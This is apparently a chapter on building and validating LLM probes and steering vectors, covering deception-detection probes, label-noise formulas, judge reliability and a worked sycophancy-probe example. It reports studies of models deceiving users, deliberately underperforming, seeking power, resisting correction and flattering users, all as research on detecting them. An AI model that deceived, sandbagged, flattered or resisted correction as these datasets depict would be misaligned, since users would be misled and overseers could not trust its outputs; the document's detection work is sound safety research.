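These estimates are uncertain because the main analysis used only four models. The models' share of the variance was 3.2% in the Qwen3 family and 13.1% in OLMo-2. One person designed all 36 pairs, so they may vary more or less than prompts other researchers would write. The 400 scoring prompts also have a layout problem like the one Devbunova found. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, so some prompt pairs may score well because their directions pick up layout. Somewhat different percentages would change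 the recommended number of prompts, but not the case for using several.

### Several kinds of deception, or one concept measured noisily

Natarajan and colleagues believe that deception takes several forms with different representations, and that each needs its own probe. Noël's results suggest another explanation for the differences between probes. Each instruction pair may partly capture the same concept, along with effects of its particular wording.

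The best pair for a dataset is stable across the dataset's two halves, which seems to support the view that deception takes several forms, but the effects of wording can be stable too. Noël's slopes, which came from different wordings of a single contrast, also reproduced on new items. A pair could repeatedly work well on a dataset because the pair's instruction resembles the dataset's prompts.

The correlations between probe scores are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Natarajan and colleagues found a cluster of six types of dishonesty, including white lies, exaggeration and forgery, with an average correlation of 0.85. Counterfeiting was in a cluster by itself. Yet the dishonest instruction for forgery is to fabricate details or evidence, and the one for counterfeiting is to make up sources or evidence. It would be odd if the model represented forgery more like a white lie than like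 counterfeiting. The honest instructions differ more, since one is to admit when a claim can't be verified and the other is to cite only real sources. This favours the explanation that the clusters come from the wording of the instructions, although it is only one example.

Jayabahu's experiments are a clearer case of wording changing the probe more than the representation. The instruction told Llama-3.1-8B to report a secret value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes for the true value on the ally conversations and tested them on the rival ones. When a new probe was trained for each of 14 wordings of the instruction, AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on a fifteenth wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14. For one wording, both probes classified the ally conversations perfectly, but on the rival conversations the new probe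 scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986. The true value was therefore still easy to read from the representation, but retraining had found a direction whose predictions were reversed on the rival conversations. However, these probes were trained to detect a value stated in the prompt, which is much simpler than detecting deception.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* also gives some evidence for a shared concept. It restricted probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a few principal components of the training activations, and these probes performed almost as well on other deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. The components with the most weight in an ordinary probe seemed to encode surface features of the training data, while those that transferred seemed to encode the same contrast more abstractly. When a language model chose the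 components from examples, it closed 78% of the gap to the best choice on reports about insider trading but only 25% on deliberate underperformance. The smaller gain on underperformance is consistent with real differences between forms of deception.

Kumar's transfer tests don't settle the question. Probes trained on false answers to factual questions scored 0.753 on a dataset of contradicted beliefs in the 12B model, but 0.147 in the 27B model. Kumar concludes that types of deception become more distinct in larger models. But the datasets also differ in format and in how Kumar obtained the responses, which could reverse a probe's ranking.

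A more informative experiment would use several independently written instruction pairs for each type of deception. Let $y_{tjd}$ be the AUROC of wording $j$ for type $t$ on dataset $d$:

$$y_{tjd}=m_d+a_t+b_{tj}+c_{td}+e_{tjd}.$$

Here $m_d$ is how easy the dataset is, and $a_t$ and $b_{tj}$ are how well the type and the particular wording do in general. The term $c_{td}$ is the benefit of matching a type to a dataset, and $e_{tjd}$ is the part of the match that depends on wording, plus noise. Natarajan and colleagues used one wording per type, so their design can't separate $c_{td}$ from $e_{tjd}$. With five wordings for each of the 16 types, a researcher could estimate both. If there are several forms of deception, all five wordings for concealment should do well on datasets about concealment. If the differences come mainly from wording, results for the five should differ from each other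 about as much as they differ from results for wordings of other types.

She could also average the directions from all 80 pairs. If the pairs measure one concept with independent errors, the averaged direction should do nearly as well on each dataset as the direction from the matching type of pair. If deception has several forms, the matching type should still do better, even after she averages the directions from its five wordings. The test datasets would need honest and deceptive responses to the same prompts, since otherwise a probe could again score well by recognising the instruction.

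## What wrong labels do to a direction and to a score

A generator can produce thousands of labelled texts that no person reads, and some of the labels will be wrong. Suppose a researcher asks for emails with and without a veiled threat. The generator may write a harmless reminder about a deadline when asked for a threat, or a judge may label a clumsy apology as a threat. The researcher can replace the reminder with a new text and correct the apology's label with a better judge. But the instructions may also define a threat as any mention of bad consequences, when she wants emails meant to frighten someone. New texts and a better judge won't fix that, because labels that follow the instructions are accurate for a concept she didn't intend.

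### Random errors shorten the direction

Suppose that a share $a$ of the texts labelled positive are really negatives, and a share $b$ of those labelled negative are really positives. If the errors are random, the mislabelled texts are on average like the rest of their true class. The means of the two labelled sets are then

$$\tilde\mu^{+}=(1-a)\,\mu^{+}+a\,\mu^{-},\qquad \tilde\mu^{-}=(1-b)\,\mu^{-}+b\,\mu^{+},$$

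and subtracting them gives

$$\tilde\mu^{+}-\tilde\mu^{-}=(1-a-b)\left(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}\right).$$

If 10% of the labels on each side are wrong, the direction keeps 80% of its length and points the same way. Errors in 20% of the positives and none of the negatives have the same effect. When $a+b$ reaches 1, the direction's length is zero, and above 1 the direction reverses.

A shorter direction ranks texts in the same order, so a detector performs just as well on average. For steering, the researcher can compensate with a larger $\alpha$. But wrong labels make the estimated direction less precise, because they shrink the difference between the two means without shrinking the chance variation in them. To estimate the angle as precisely as with correct labels, she needs roughly $1/(1-a-b)^2$ times as many texts, which is 1.6 times as many with 10% errors on each side and 2.8 times as many with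 20%.

Logistic regression is also fairly tolerant of random errors. If chance flips each label with probability $f$, a text with activation $h$ has a positive label with probability

$$f+(1-2f)\,p(h),$$

where $p(h)$ is the probability that it really is a positive. For $f$ below 0.5, this rises with $p(h)$, so the ranking survives, although the probe becomes less confident. It can still memorise wrong labels, as it can memorise individual texts, but a penalty on large weights limits this.

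### Random errors lower the measured score

Wrong labels in the test set do more visible damage. Let $A$ be the AUROC that a detector would have with correct labels. Now draw one text labelled positive and one labelled negative. Both labels are right with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, and the labelled positive then scores higher with probability $A$. Both are wrong with probability $ab$, and the chance is then $1-A$. If exactly one is wrong, the two texts belong to the same class and the chance is 0.5. Adding up the cases gives

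$$A_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(1-a-b)\,(A-0.5).$$

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 scores 0.86, and even a perfect detector scores only 0.90. A researcher who doesn't know about the errors may look for a better layer or probe when there is little left to gain.

Label errors distort comparisons between concepts most. Suppose a probe for politeness has a true AUROC of 0.90 and is tested on clean labels, while a probe for veiled threats has a true AUROC of 0.95 and is tested on labels with the 10% errors. The measured scores are 0.90 and 0.86, so the model appears to represent politeness more clearly. Detectors tested on the same labels keep their order on average, but the gaps between their scores shrink.

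### Errors that depend on the text

A judge is more likely to mislabel some texts than others. Suppose it tends to label any long email as containing a threat. Suppose also that a model's activations have two numbers, the first rising with the threat and the second with length. There are 100 positives at $(2,0)$, 50 short negatives at $(0,-1)$ and 50 long negatives at $(0,1)$. The table shows what happens if the judge labels 20 of the negatives as positives.

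| Mislabelled negatives | Mean of labelled positives | Mean of labelled negatives | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 10 short and 10 long, as expected from random errors | (1.67, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.67, 0) |
| 20 long | (1.67, 0.17) | (0, −0.25) | (1.67, 0.42) |

Random errors only shorten the direction. The errors on long emails also tilt it 14 degrees towards length, because they raise the average length of the positives and lower that of the negatives. A larger sample with the same pattern of errors would produce the same tilt.

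If the same judge labels the test set, the tilted direction scores higher than the correct one. On texts with the 20 long negatives mislabelled, the tilted direction has an AUROC of 0.97 and the correct one 0.92, so a researcher choosing by score would pick the wrong direction. With correct labels, both directions separate these texts perfectly, and the tilt would cause mistakes only on much longer emails.

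Errors of this kind are probably common in generated data, since a text that resembles the positives is easier to mislabel, as with the false negatives in search data. A generator's failures can also form a class of their own. Suppose it refuses a share $a$ of the requests for threats, and the refusals, with mean activation $r$, stay among the positives. The direction becomes

$$(1-a)\left(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}\right)+a\left(r-\mu^{-}\right).$$

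A refusal rate of 10% turns the direction by 29 degrees if refusals differ from the negatives five times as much as threats do and the two differences are at right angles.

### Steering with corrupted data

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, deliberately corrupted training data to test how many bad examples a steering direction can tolerate. They used three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and two-choice questions from Anthropic's evaluation datasets. The questions covered six behaviours, including seeking power, seeking wealth and resisting correction. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 800 pairs and tested the steering on 200 others. Their main score was how much more the model favoured the answer that matches the behaviour, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model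 gives to possible next tokens.

They corrupted up to 40% of the pairs in one of three ways: replacing both texts with random characters, swapping the labels within the pair, or substituting a pair from another behaviour. Here $w$ is the clean direction, $w'$ is the direction of the other behaviour and $p$ is the share of corrupted pairs. The formulas above predict that random text leaves $(1-p)\,w$, because it has the same average on both sides and cancels. Swapped labels should leave $(1-2p)\,w$, and pairs from another behaviour should give $(1-p)\,w+p\,w'$. The table shows these predictions for $p=0.3$, assuming $w'$ is as long as $w$ and using two of the cosines that Anderson and colleagues measured between behaviours.

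| Corruption of 30% of the pairs | Length left along the clean direction | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 70% | 0° |
| Swapped labels | 40% | 0° |
| An opposed behaviour (cosine −0.67) | 50% | 24° |
| A similar behaviour (cosine 0.80) | 94% | 11° |

The measurements fit this pattern well. Random text shortened the direction but hardly turned it, and steering weakened little even at 40% random text. Swapped labels shortened the direction much more, and steering became clearly weaker for most behaviours once more than 20% of the labels were swapped. The formulas help explain the difference, since 40% random text and 20% swapped labels both leave 60% of the direction's length. Only pairs from another behaviour turned the direction substantially.

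Anderson and colleagues conclude that steering tolerates corruption of about 10 to 20% of the data. That figure depends on how they set the steering strength. They tuned it on the clean direction and kept it fixed, so any shortening of the direction counted as a loss of steering. In practice a researcher would tune the strength on the direction she has, which they note would remove almost all the harm from swapped labels.

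The figure may be too generous for errors that turn the direction. In a preliminary experiment, steering stayed effective when artificial activations turned the direction by up to moderate angles. The intended behaviour can therefore look normal while the direction also promotes something else. Mixing in data for an opposed behaviour weakened steering towards the intended behaviour. It also raised the injected behaviour's score in the smallest model, but not in some tests on the two larger models.

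Part of that rise may only be weaker suppression of the injected behaviour. The clean direction has a cosine of −0.67 with the direction for the injected behaviour, so it steers the model away from that behaviour. If the two directions are equally long, their mixture still points away from the injected behaviour until about 40% of the pairs are corrupt. Below that level, the model would show more of the injected behaviour than under clean steering, but not necessarily more than without any steering.

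Data from a similar behaviour had smaller and less consistent effects. It sometimes improved steering towards the intended behaviour, but it still shifted the model towards the injected one. This case is the closest to a generator writing about a related topic instead of the requested one, for example power instead of wealth.

More data of the same quality doesn't reduce the harm from wrong labels. With 8,068 training pairs instead of 800, the results varied less between runs, but the harm was about the same. The formulas also predict this, because they don't include the number of examples.

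### Robust means

If a few bad examples distort an average, the researcher can instead use an estimate that gives outliers less weight. Anderson and colleagues had the most success with an estimator that Lee and Valiant published in 2022. It computes the ordinary mean, gives activations less weight the farther they are from it, and averages again.

This should work better when fewer labels are wrong. If 20% of the texts labelled positive are really negative, their ordinary mean lies a fifth of the way from the correct texts to the wrong ones, so the wrong texts are four times as far from it along that axis as the correct ones. If 40% are wrong, they are only 1.5 times as far away. In real activations, variation along thousands of other axes adds to every distance and makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

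The results broadly follow this reasoning. With up to 30% random text, the robust estimate steered as well as the clean direction. It did nearly as well with swapped labels, mainly by restoring the vector's length, but not when 40% of the labels were swapped. It also removed most of the effect of an opposed behaviour, and it changed almost nothing when the data were clean.

The robust mean was unreliable when the contaminating data showed a similar behaviour. When Anderson and colleagues mixed power-seeking data into wealth-seeking data, the robust direction was closer to the power-seeking direction than the ordinary difference in means was. The estimator had apparently treated the genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers. A robust mean is therefore least reliable when the wrong examples are near misses, which are probably the most common mistakes in generated data.

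Three other robust estimators did little better than the ordinary mean, and one often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the activations don't have the bell-shaped distribution these methods assume, and that there are too few examples for so many dimensions.

They also tried taking the robust mean of the differences within pairs, which gives a different result, as it would not with ordinary means. This paired version usually removed less of the corruption than the unpaired one, even though a swapped pair should stand out among the differences.

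### Probes trained on flipped labels

The broadest test of how random label errors affect probes covers 113 datasets, on subjects from grammar to athletes' sports. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. They compared logistic regression on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with logistic regression on 128 features from a sparse autoencoder. They had expected the autoencoder to help in difficult conditions because its features are meant to correspond to separate concepts.

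It gave no meaningful improvement at any level of error, and the ordinary probe did better on average across the datasets. A researcher who suspects random label errors therefore has little reason to switch to these features. The experiment did not test errors that depend on the text, because the labels were flipped at random.

In their experiments with few training texts or unequal classes, Kantamneni and colleagues chose between methods by their scores on validation data. They didn't do this in the experiments with flipped labels, because the validation labels were wrong too. By the AUROC formula, random errors preserve the order of the methods on average. But with 40% of labels flipped, a true difference of 0.02 between two methods shrinks to 0.004, while each score on about 200 validation texts has a standard error of around 0.04. A single experiment is therefore almost useless for ranking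 two methods this close.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found label errors in CoLA that nobody had added deliberately. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences that linguists marked as acceptable or unacceptable English. One autoencoder feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it contradicted the labels did look ungrammatical to the researchers. Ordinary logistic regression identified similar sentences. A probe can therefore point to errors in its own training labels if it hasn't learned to reproduce them.

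A vote by three language models on 1,000 sentences contradicted 25% of the labels. Native speakers disagreed with only 13% in a check by Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, who created the dataset. If 13% of the labels are wrong and the vote's errors are independent of the label errors, the vote must be wrong on about 16% of the sentences to produce 25% disagreement. So the 25% is not a reliable estimate of how many labels are wrong.

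Three classifiers trained on the original labels agreed with the vote about equally often overall. On the disputed sentences alone, the single feature did best, then a probe on 128 features, then ordinary logistic regression. This does not show that the feature is a better classifier, because a classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would get every disputed sentence wrong, since those are the sentences where the vote and the original label differ. And because the feature's overall accuracy was about the same as the others', it must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.

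### What a label denotes

The formulas so far assume that each text has a correct label for the intended concept. Researchers studying honesty often use "false" as a stand-in for "disbelieved by the model" or "said by the model to deceive," but a statement can have one of these properties without the others.

| What the model does | Statement is false | Model disbelieves it | Said to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
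| Repeats a popular misconception that it has absorbed | Yes | No | No |
| Writes a liar's lines for a play, at the user's request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleads a user about a fact it knows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tries to mislead a user, but is wrong about the fact | No | Yes | Yes |

Labels taken from a database of facts mark whether a statement is false. To label disbelief, a researcher has to find out what the model answers when it has no reason to mislead. Labeling deception requires evidence of intent to mislead. Many datasets instead label examples by the instruction the model received, so a probe can learn to detect the instruction rather than deception.

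Labeling statements by one property to detect another can lower the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose the researcher wants to detect disbelief but labels statements by whether they are false, and the model believes 15% of the false statements. If it also believes all the true ones, then $a=0.15$ and $b=0$, and a perfect detector of disbelief gets an AUROC of only 0.925. The errors also aren't random, because misconceptions tend to sound plausible, so the direction may tilt as it did with long emails. A more accurate fact-checker would not correct these labels, because the statements really are false.

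The word "true" needs a definition as well. In *SpongeBob SquarePants*, the city of Bikini Bottom lies in the Pacific Ocean. A generator asked for true statements about cities might include that one, and a judge could reasonably accept or reject it. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such decisions matter by testing 21 open models on statements about cities, medical treatments and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, the study used fictional ones and synthetic ones about invented names, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates.

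They first trained a probe to separate the true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled one other group, such as the fictional statements, as true and retrained the probe. They compared the two probes on actually true statements that neither had seen in training. The table gives the share of these statements, over all 21 models, that a difference-in-means probe classified differently after the relabelling. In the last row, the relabelled group consists of random activation vectors.

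| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medical treatments | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional statements | 11% | 8% | 13% |
| Synthetic, with names spelled like real ones | 16% | 9% | 17% |
| Synthetic, with names spelled like fictional ones | 13% | 11% | 22% |
| Random vectors | 35% | 49% | 74% |

The main probe used by Dies and colleagues, which learns separate directions for true, false and neither, was more stable. Relabelling random vectors as true changed its classification of 8% of the true statements about word definitions, compared with 74% for difference-in-means. They attribute the instability of difference-in-means to its reliance on group averages, and don't think the model's own representation is unstable. Their explanation fits the formulas, in which any relabelled group shifts the mean in proportion to its size and its distance from the rest.

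Some of these changes could come from a shift in the cut-off, which would not change the ranking of the statements. But in an earlier version of the study, with 16 models, relabelling rotated the difference-in-means direction by nearly 90 degrees in some models, so a shifted cut-off is unlikely to explain all of the changes.

Dies and colleagues conclude that relabelling unfamiliar, synthetic statements generally disturbs a model's truth judgements more than relabelling familiar, fictional ones. The evidence from probes is mixed. In the earlier version of the paper, difference-in-means showed the opposite order, as relabelling fictional statements changed 17 to 48% of the classifications and relabelling synthetic ones changed 1 to 9%. The groups also differ in size, and a larger group should shift the mean more. For cities, there are 1,752 synthetic statements with realistic names and 700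 fictional ones.

The fairest comparison is on word definitions, where there are about 2,400 fictional statements and about 2,400 synthetic ones with similar spelling. The synthetic statements changed 22% of the difference-in-means classifications, while the fictional ones changed 13%. For the main probe, the synthetic statements changed slightly fewer classifications than the fictional ones, 10% against 12%. It is still uncertain whether familiarity matters, but a researcher who uses difference-in-means should decide whether fiction counts as true before generating any statements.

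## Checking a generated dataset

Once a researcher has decided what a label means, she can check whether the generated texts fit it. In an invented example, she wants a probe for sycophancy and has a generator write 1,000 pairs of replies, ten on each of 100 topics. Both replies in a pair respond to a user's false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The sycophantic reply (the positive) endorses the claim, and the honest reply (the negative) corrects it. In 100 of the pairs, the honest reply is also warm and complimentary, which makes it a hard negative.

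### Removing duplicates

She starts by looking for texts that share many five-word sequences. She compares user messages with each other, sycophantic replies with each other, and honest replies with each other. She doesn't compare the two replies within a pair. Well-matched replies are near-duplicates by design, so deduplicating the whole file at once would delete the best pairs.

The search finds 12 pairs that copy another pair exactly and 48 that differ from another pair by only a few words. Copies could end up in both the training and test sets and inflate the score, so she deletes all 60, which leaves 940 pairs.

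### Labelling with a second model

The generator may not have written what she asked for, so she has a judge model label all 1,880 replies. The judge gets her written definition and one exchange at a time, in random order and without the intended label. It comes from a different model family than the generator, because judges can favour related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges were biased towards models trained on data from a generator related to the judge, such as an earlier version of it or another model in its family.

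Using a judge from a different model family doesn't make its errors independent of the generator's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. This rate was only about 2 percentage points higher when the models came from the same company, or 7 points higher in a larger set of models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge.

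Judges often make the same errors, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that ten judges built from five small open models gave only as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Among the most capable models, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07, so a small open model is a more independent second judge than another leading model would be, though a less accurate one.

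In the example, the judge contradicts 76 labels, each in a different pair. The researcher reads all 76 replies and finds that the generator was wrong in 40 cases and the judge in 36. Most of the judge's mistakes are on warm honest replies. She drops the 40 pairs with a generator error and keeps the other 36, which leaves 900 pairs. The generator and the judge share any errors that remain in the replies she hasn't read, so only a person is likely to find them.

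### How well judges agree with people

On some tasks, a judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour, reports that its judge matched human annotators on 86.7% of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) is closer to sycophancy, because its judge labels how models respond when a user disagrees with them. The judge chose among four outcomes for the disputed claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert, and 0.54 between two experts. The paper suggests that much of the difficulty is in telling the four outcomes apart. But when the two experts agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, so some of the difficulty was specific to the judge. Reducing the outcomes to keeping or dropping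 the claim raised the match rate to 85.2%, which favours a yes-or-no label like the one in the example.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three people label texts for 14 political science studies. On the more reliable tasks, the models agreed with one person on about 89% of the texts that the other two people labeled the same way, but on only 66% of the texts those two labeled differently. Clearer instructions for one task raised human agreement from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Most recent models also improved, but two small ones got worse. A researcher should therefore check whether her definition covers the disputed cases before blaming the judge for disagreements.

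Nakamura and colleagues recommend having people review the texts on which models disagree. This is a good way to find gaps in a definition, but the error rate among those texts would overstate the rate in the whole dataset, so estimating the overall rate requires a random sample.

### A hand-checked sample

The researcher divides each class at its median length, which gives four groups of 450 replies, and draws 50 at random from each. She and a colleague label these 200 replies separately, without seeing the existing labels. They agree on 190, for a kappa of 0.90, and settle the other ten by discussion. The dataset's labels are wrong for six of the 200 replies, or 3%.

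For an observed error rate $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Six errors in 200 give an interval of about 1.4 to 6.4%, so between 25 and 115 of the 1,800 labels could be wrong. The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't cover mistakes that both readers make.

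An overall rate of 3% may seem acceptable, but the errors are not evenly spread.

| Group | Errors in 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, short | 0 | 0 to 7.1% |
| Sycophantic, long | 5 | 4.3 to 21.4% |
| Honest, short | 1 | 0.4 to 10.5% |
| Honest, long | 0 | 0 to 7.1% |

If errors were equally likely everywhere, the chance of finding at least five of the six errors in any one group would be less than 2%. All five replies endorse the false claim at first and then correct it in the last paragraph. The researcher reads the other 400 long sycophantic replies and finds 36 more with the same error. She drops these 36 pairs and the six found in the sample, which leaves 858 pairs.

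Agreement can also vary widely between the categories of a single scheme. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), which studies evaluative language, people reached an alpha of 0.38 on whether a text was evaluative, but no more than 0.19 on one type of evaluation. Alpha can also be low because very few labels are positive. In four of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though people agreed on more than 85% of the texts. A paper should therefore report both raw agreement and a measure corrected for chance.

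### Looking for likely label errors

Confident learning is a method for finding wrong labels without reading every text. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start with a classifier's predictions for texts outside its training set, which cross-validation can provide for the whole dataset. For each class $j$, they set a threshold

$$t_j=\text{mean of }\hat p(j\mid x)\text{ over the texts labelled }j .$$

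The method counts a text as a likely member of class $j$, despite its different label, if its predicted probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. Suppose replies labelled sycophantic have an average predicted probability of 0.85 for that class. A reply labelled honest is then suspect if its probability of being sycophantic is at least 0.85. A probability of 0.70 would not be enough, even though the classifier would call that reply sycophantic.

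The researcher keeps both replies of a pair in the same fold, because splitting a pair could make the method flag a correct label. She also uses embeddings from another model instead of the activations she plans to probe. If she used those activations, she would remove texts that are hard to classify with them, which would make the later test too easy.

The method flags 60 replies. She reads them all and finds that 8 have wrong labels. Of the 52 with correct labels, 37 are warm honest replies, which are her hard negatives. The dataset still has 86 of these, so deleting everything the method flagged would remove 43% of them and make warmth a better predictor of the label. She drops only the 8 pairs with wrong labels and keeps 850.

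Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a text's true class. Here it also depends on the text, since the errors were concentrated in long replies with a late correction. The classifier's confidence alone can't distinguish a wrong label from an unusual text with a correct one. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a similar problem in a standard set of small images, where the errors that confident learning produced did not match those that people recognised.

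### Surface baselines

Next, the researcher tests how well she can predict the labels without using anything the model has learned. She holds out 20 topics, or 170 pairs, as a test set.

Length alone has an AUROC of 0.70, because honest replies explain the correction and tend to be longer. She picks the 240 pairs with the largest difference in length and has the generator rewrite both replies to the same target length. She rewrites both because changing only the honest replies would add a new difference between the sides. The judge accepts all the rewrites, and she finds no errors in a random sample of 100, which gives an interval of 0 to 3.7% for the error rate. The AUROC for length falls to 0.53.

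A bag-of-words classifier scores 0.88, relying on words such as "absolutely" and "actually". She can't remove all of these words without making the replies unnatural, so she keeps them and plans a test in which they are less useful. Scores this high are common on generated data, including the data in *AxBench*.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, report that a simple classifier using only counts of words and short phrases nearly matched probes at detecting malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. The classifier, naive Bayes, was 84 to 100% accurate and usually above 95%.

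Two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so similar scores don't prove that the probes relied on wording. Later experiments provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless requests, the probes classified 83 to 100% of them correctly. Probes detected at most 43% of the malicious prompts from two datasets they hadn't been trained on.

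A third baseline is a probe on a copy of the model with random weights. The copy's activations still depend on which tokens the text contains, but they reflect nothing learned in training. In the example, this probe scores 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the probe on the trained model.

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) used this baseline in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* to test whether Mistral-7B represents a text's genre. Their probes did better on the trained model than on the random one, so the researchers concluded that the probes found true representations instead of relying on spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because training also improves how a model represents confounds. A trained model probably represents warmth better than a random one, so a sycophancy probe that relied on warmth could also beat the baseline.

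### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has memorised its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this for probes that predict a word's part of speech. In its control task, each distinct word has the same randomly assigned part of speech wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

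| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations, because that probe could have done nearly as well by memorising words.

Selectivity doesn't reliably rank every kind of probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.5% on a control task, 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

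Control tasks for longer texts need to group examples by something other than repeated words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from models' step-by-step reasoning to predict which ones will work when patched into another run. Activations from early positions work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

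The sycophancy researcher can do the same with pairs by swapping the labels in a random half of them. A probe trained on these labels should score about 0.5 on test pairs whose labels were swapped in the same way. It scores 0.51 at a layer she fixed in advance, but 0.56 at the best of 32 layers. Choosing the layer by its test score could therefore inflate her result, so she chooses it using topics held out from the training data.

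| Check | AUROC in the example | What a score near 0.5 would rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.53 | A general tendency for one side to be longer | Every other difference |
| Bag-of-words | 0.88 | Word choice as a simple explanation | Word order, layout and tone |
| Model with random weights | 0.81 | Anything a probe can easily read without training the model | Confounds that the model learned to represent |
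| Labels swapped within pairs | 0.51 | Inflation from the testing procedure | Any real difference between the sides, including confounds |

When the baseline scores high, the ordinary test set can't show whether the probe uses the same clue. To find out, the researcher needs texts for which the clue and the concept give different labels.

### Tests after training

She measures the probe's AUROC, 0.97, on topics excluded from training, and keeps both replies of each pair on the same side of the split. If the user messages had come from several collections, she would have held out whole collections too. She then runs four more tests.

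| Positives and negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All sycophantic replies and the warm honest ones | 0.84 |
| Curt sycophantic replies and warm honest ones | 0.68 |
| Replies from another generator | 0.93 |
| Replies from real conversations, labelled by two people | 0.79 |

The overall score is high mostly because the negatives are easy. The drop to 0.68 suggests that the probe relies partly on warmth, so the researcher has the generator write 300 more pairs, each with a curt sycophantic reply and a warm honest one. She runs the same checks on them, adds them to the training data and tests the new probe on new topics. The AUROC on curt sycophantic and warm honest replies rises to 0.90, but on ordinary pairs it falls from 0.97 to 0.95, a loss she accepts.

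The new probe scores 0.86 on the real conversations. With 60 positives and 60 negatives, the 95% interval is about 0.79 to 0.93, so she needs more of these texts before she can make precise claims about natural data. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also saw a large gap in scores between generated and natural text. Their best genre probe reached an F1 of 0.98 on generated text and 0.71 on text from the web. The web collection had eight categories instead of five, and they were harder to tell apart, so the source of the text probably explains only part of the difference.

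The researcher then repeats the whole process with four new sets of instructions for the generator. On the real conversations, the five probes score 0.78, 0.81, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88. She reports the mean of 0.83 and the range rather than presenting her first result of 0.86 as typical.

### Checking by steering

Steering can test whether the direction affects what the model writes. The researcher gives the model 200 new messages with false claims. A judge labels 22% of its replies as sycophantic without steering and 44% with it. Steering with random directions of the same length gives an average of 23%, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the increase.

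These percentages include the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a judged rate $\hat p$ with

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1},$$

where $q_1$ is the share of true positives that the judge labels correctly and $q_0$ the same share for true negatives. The researcher estimates them from 100 sycophantic and 100 honest replies that she labels by hand. With $q_1=0.90$ and $q_0=0.85$, the rates become 9% without steering and 39% with it. Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes the uncertainty from both samples, is about 27 to 50% for the steered replies.

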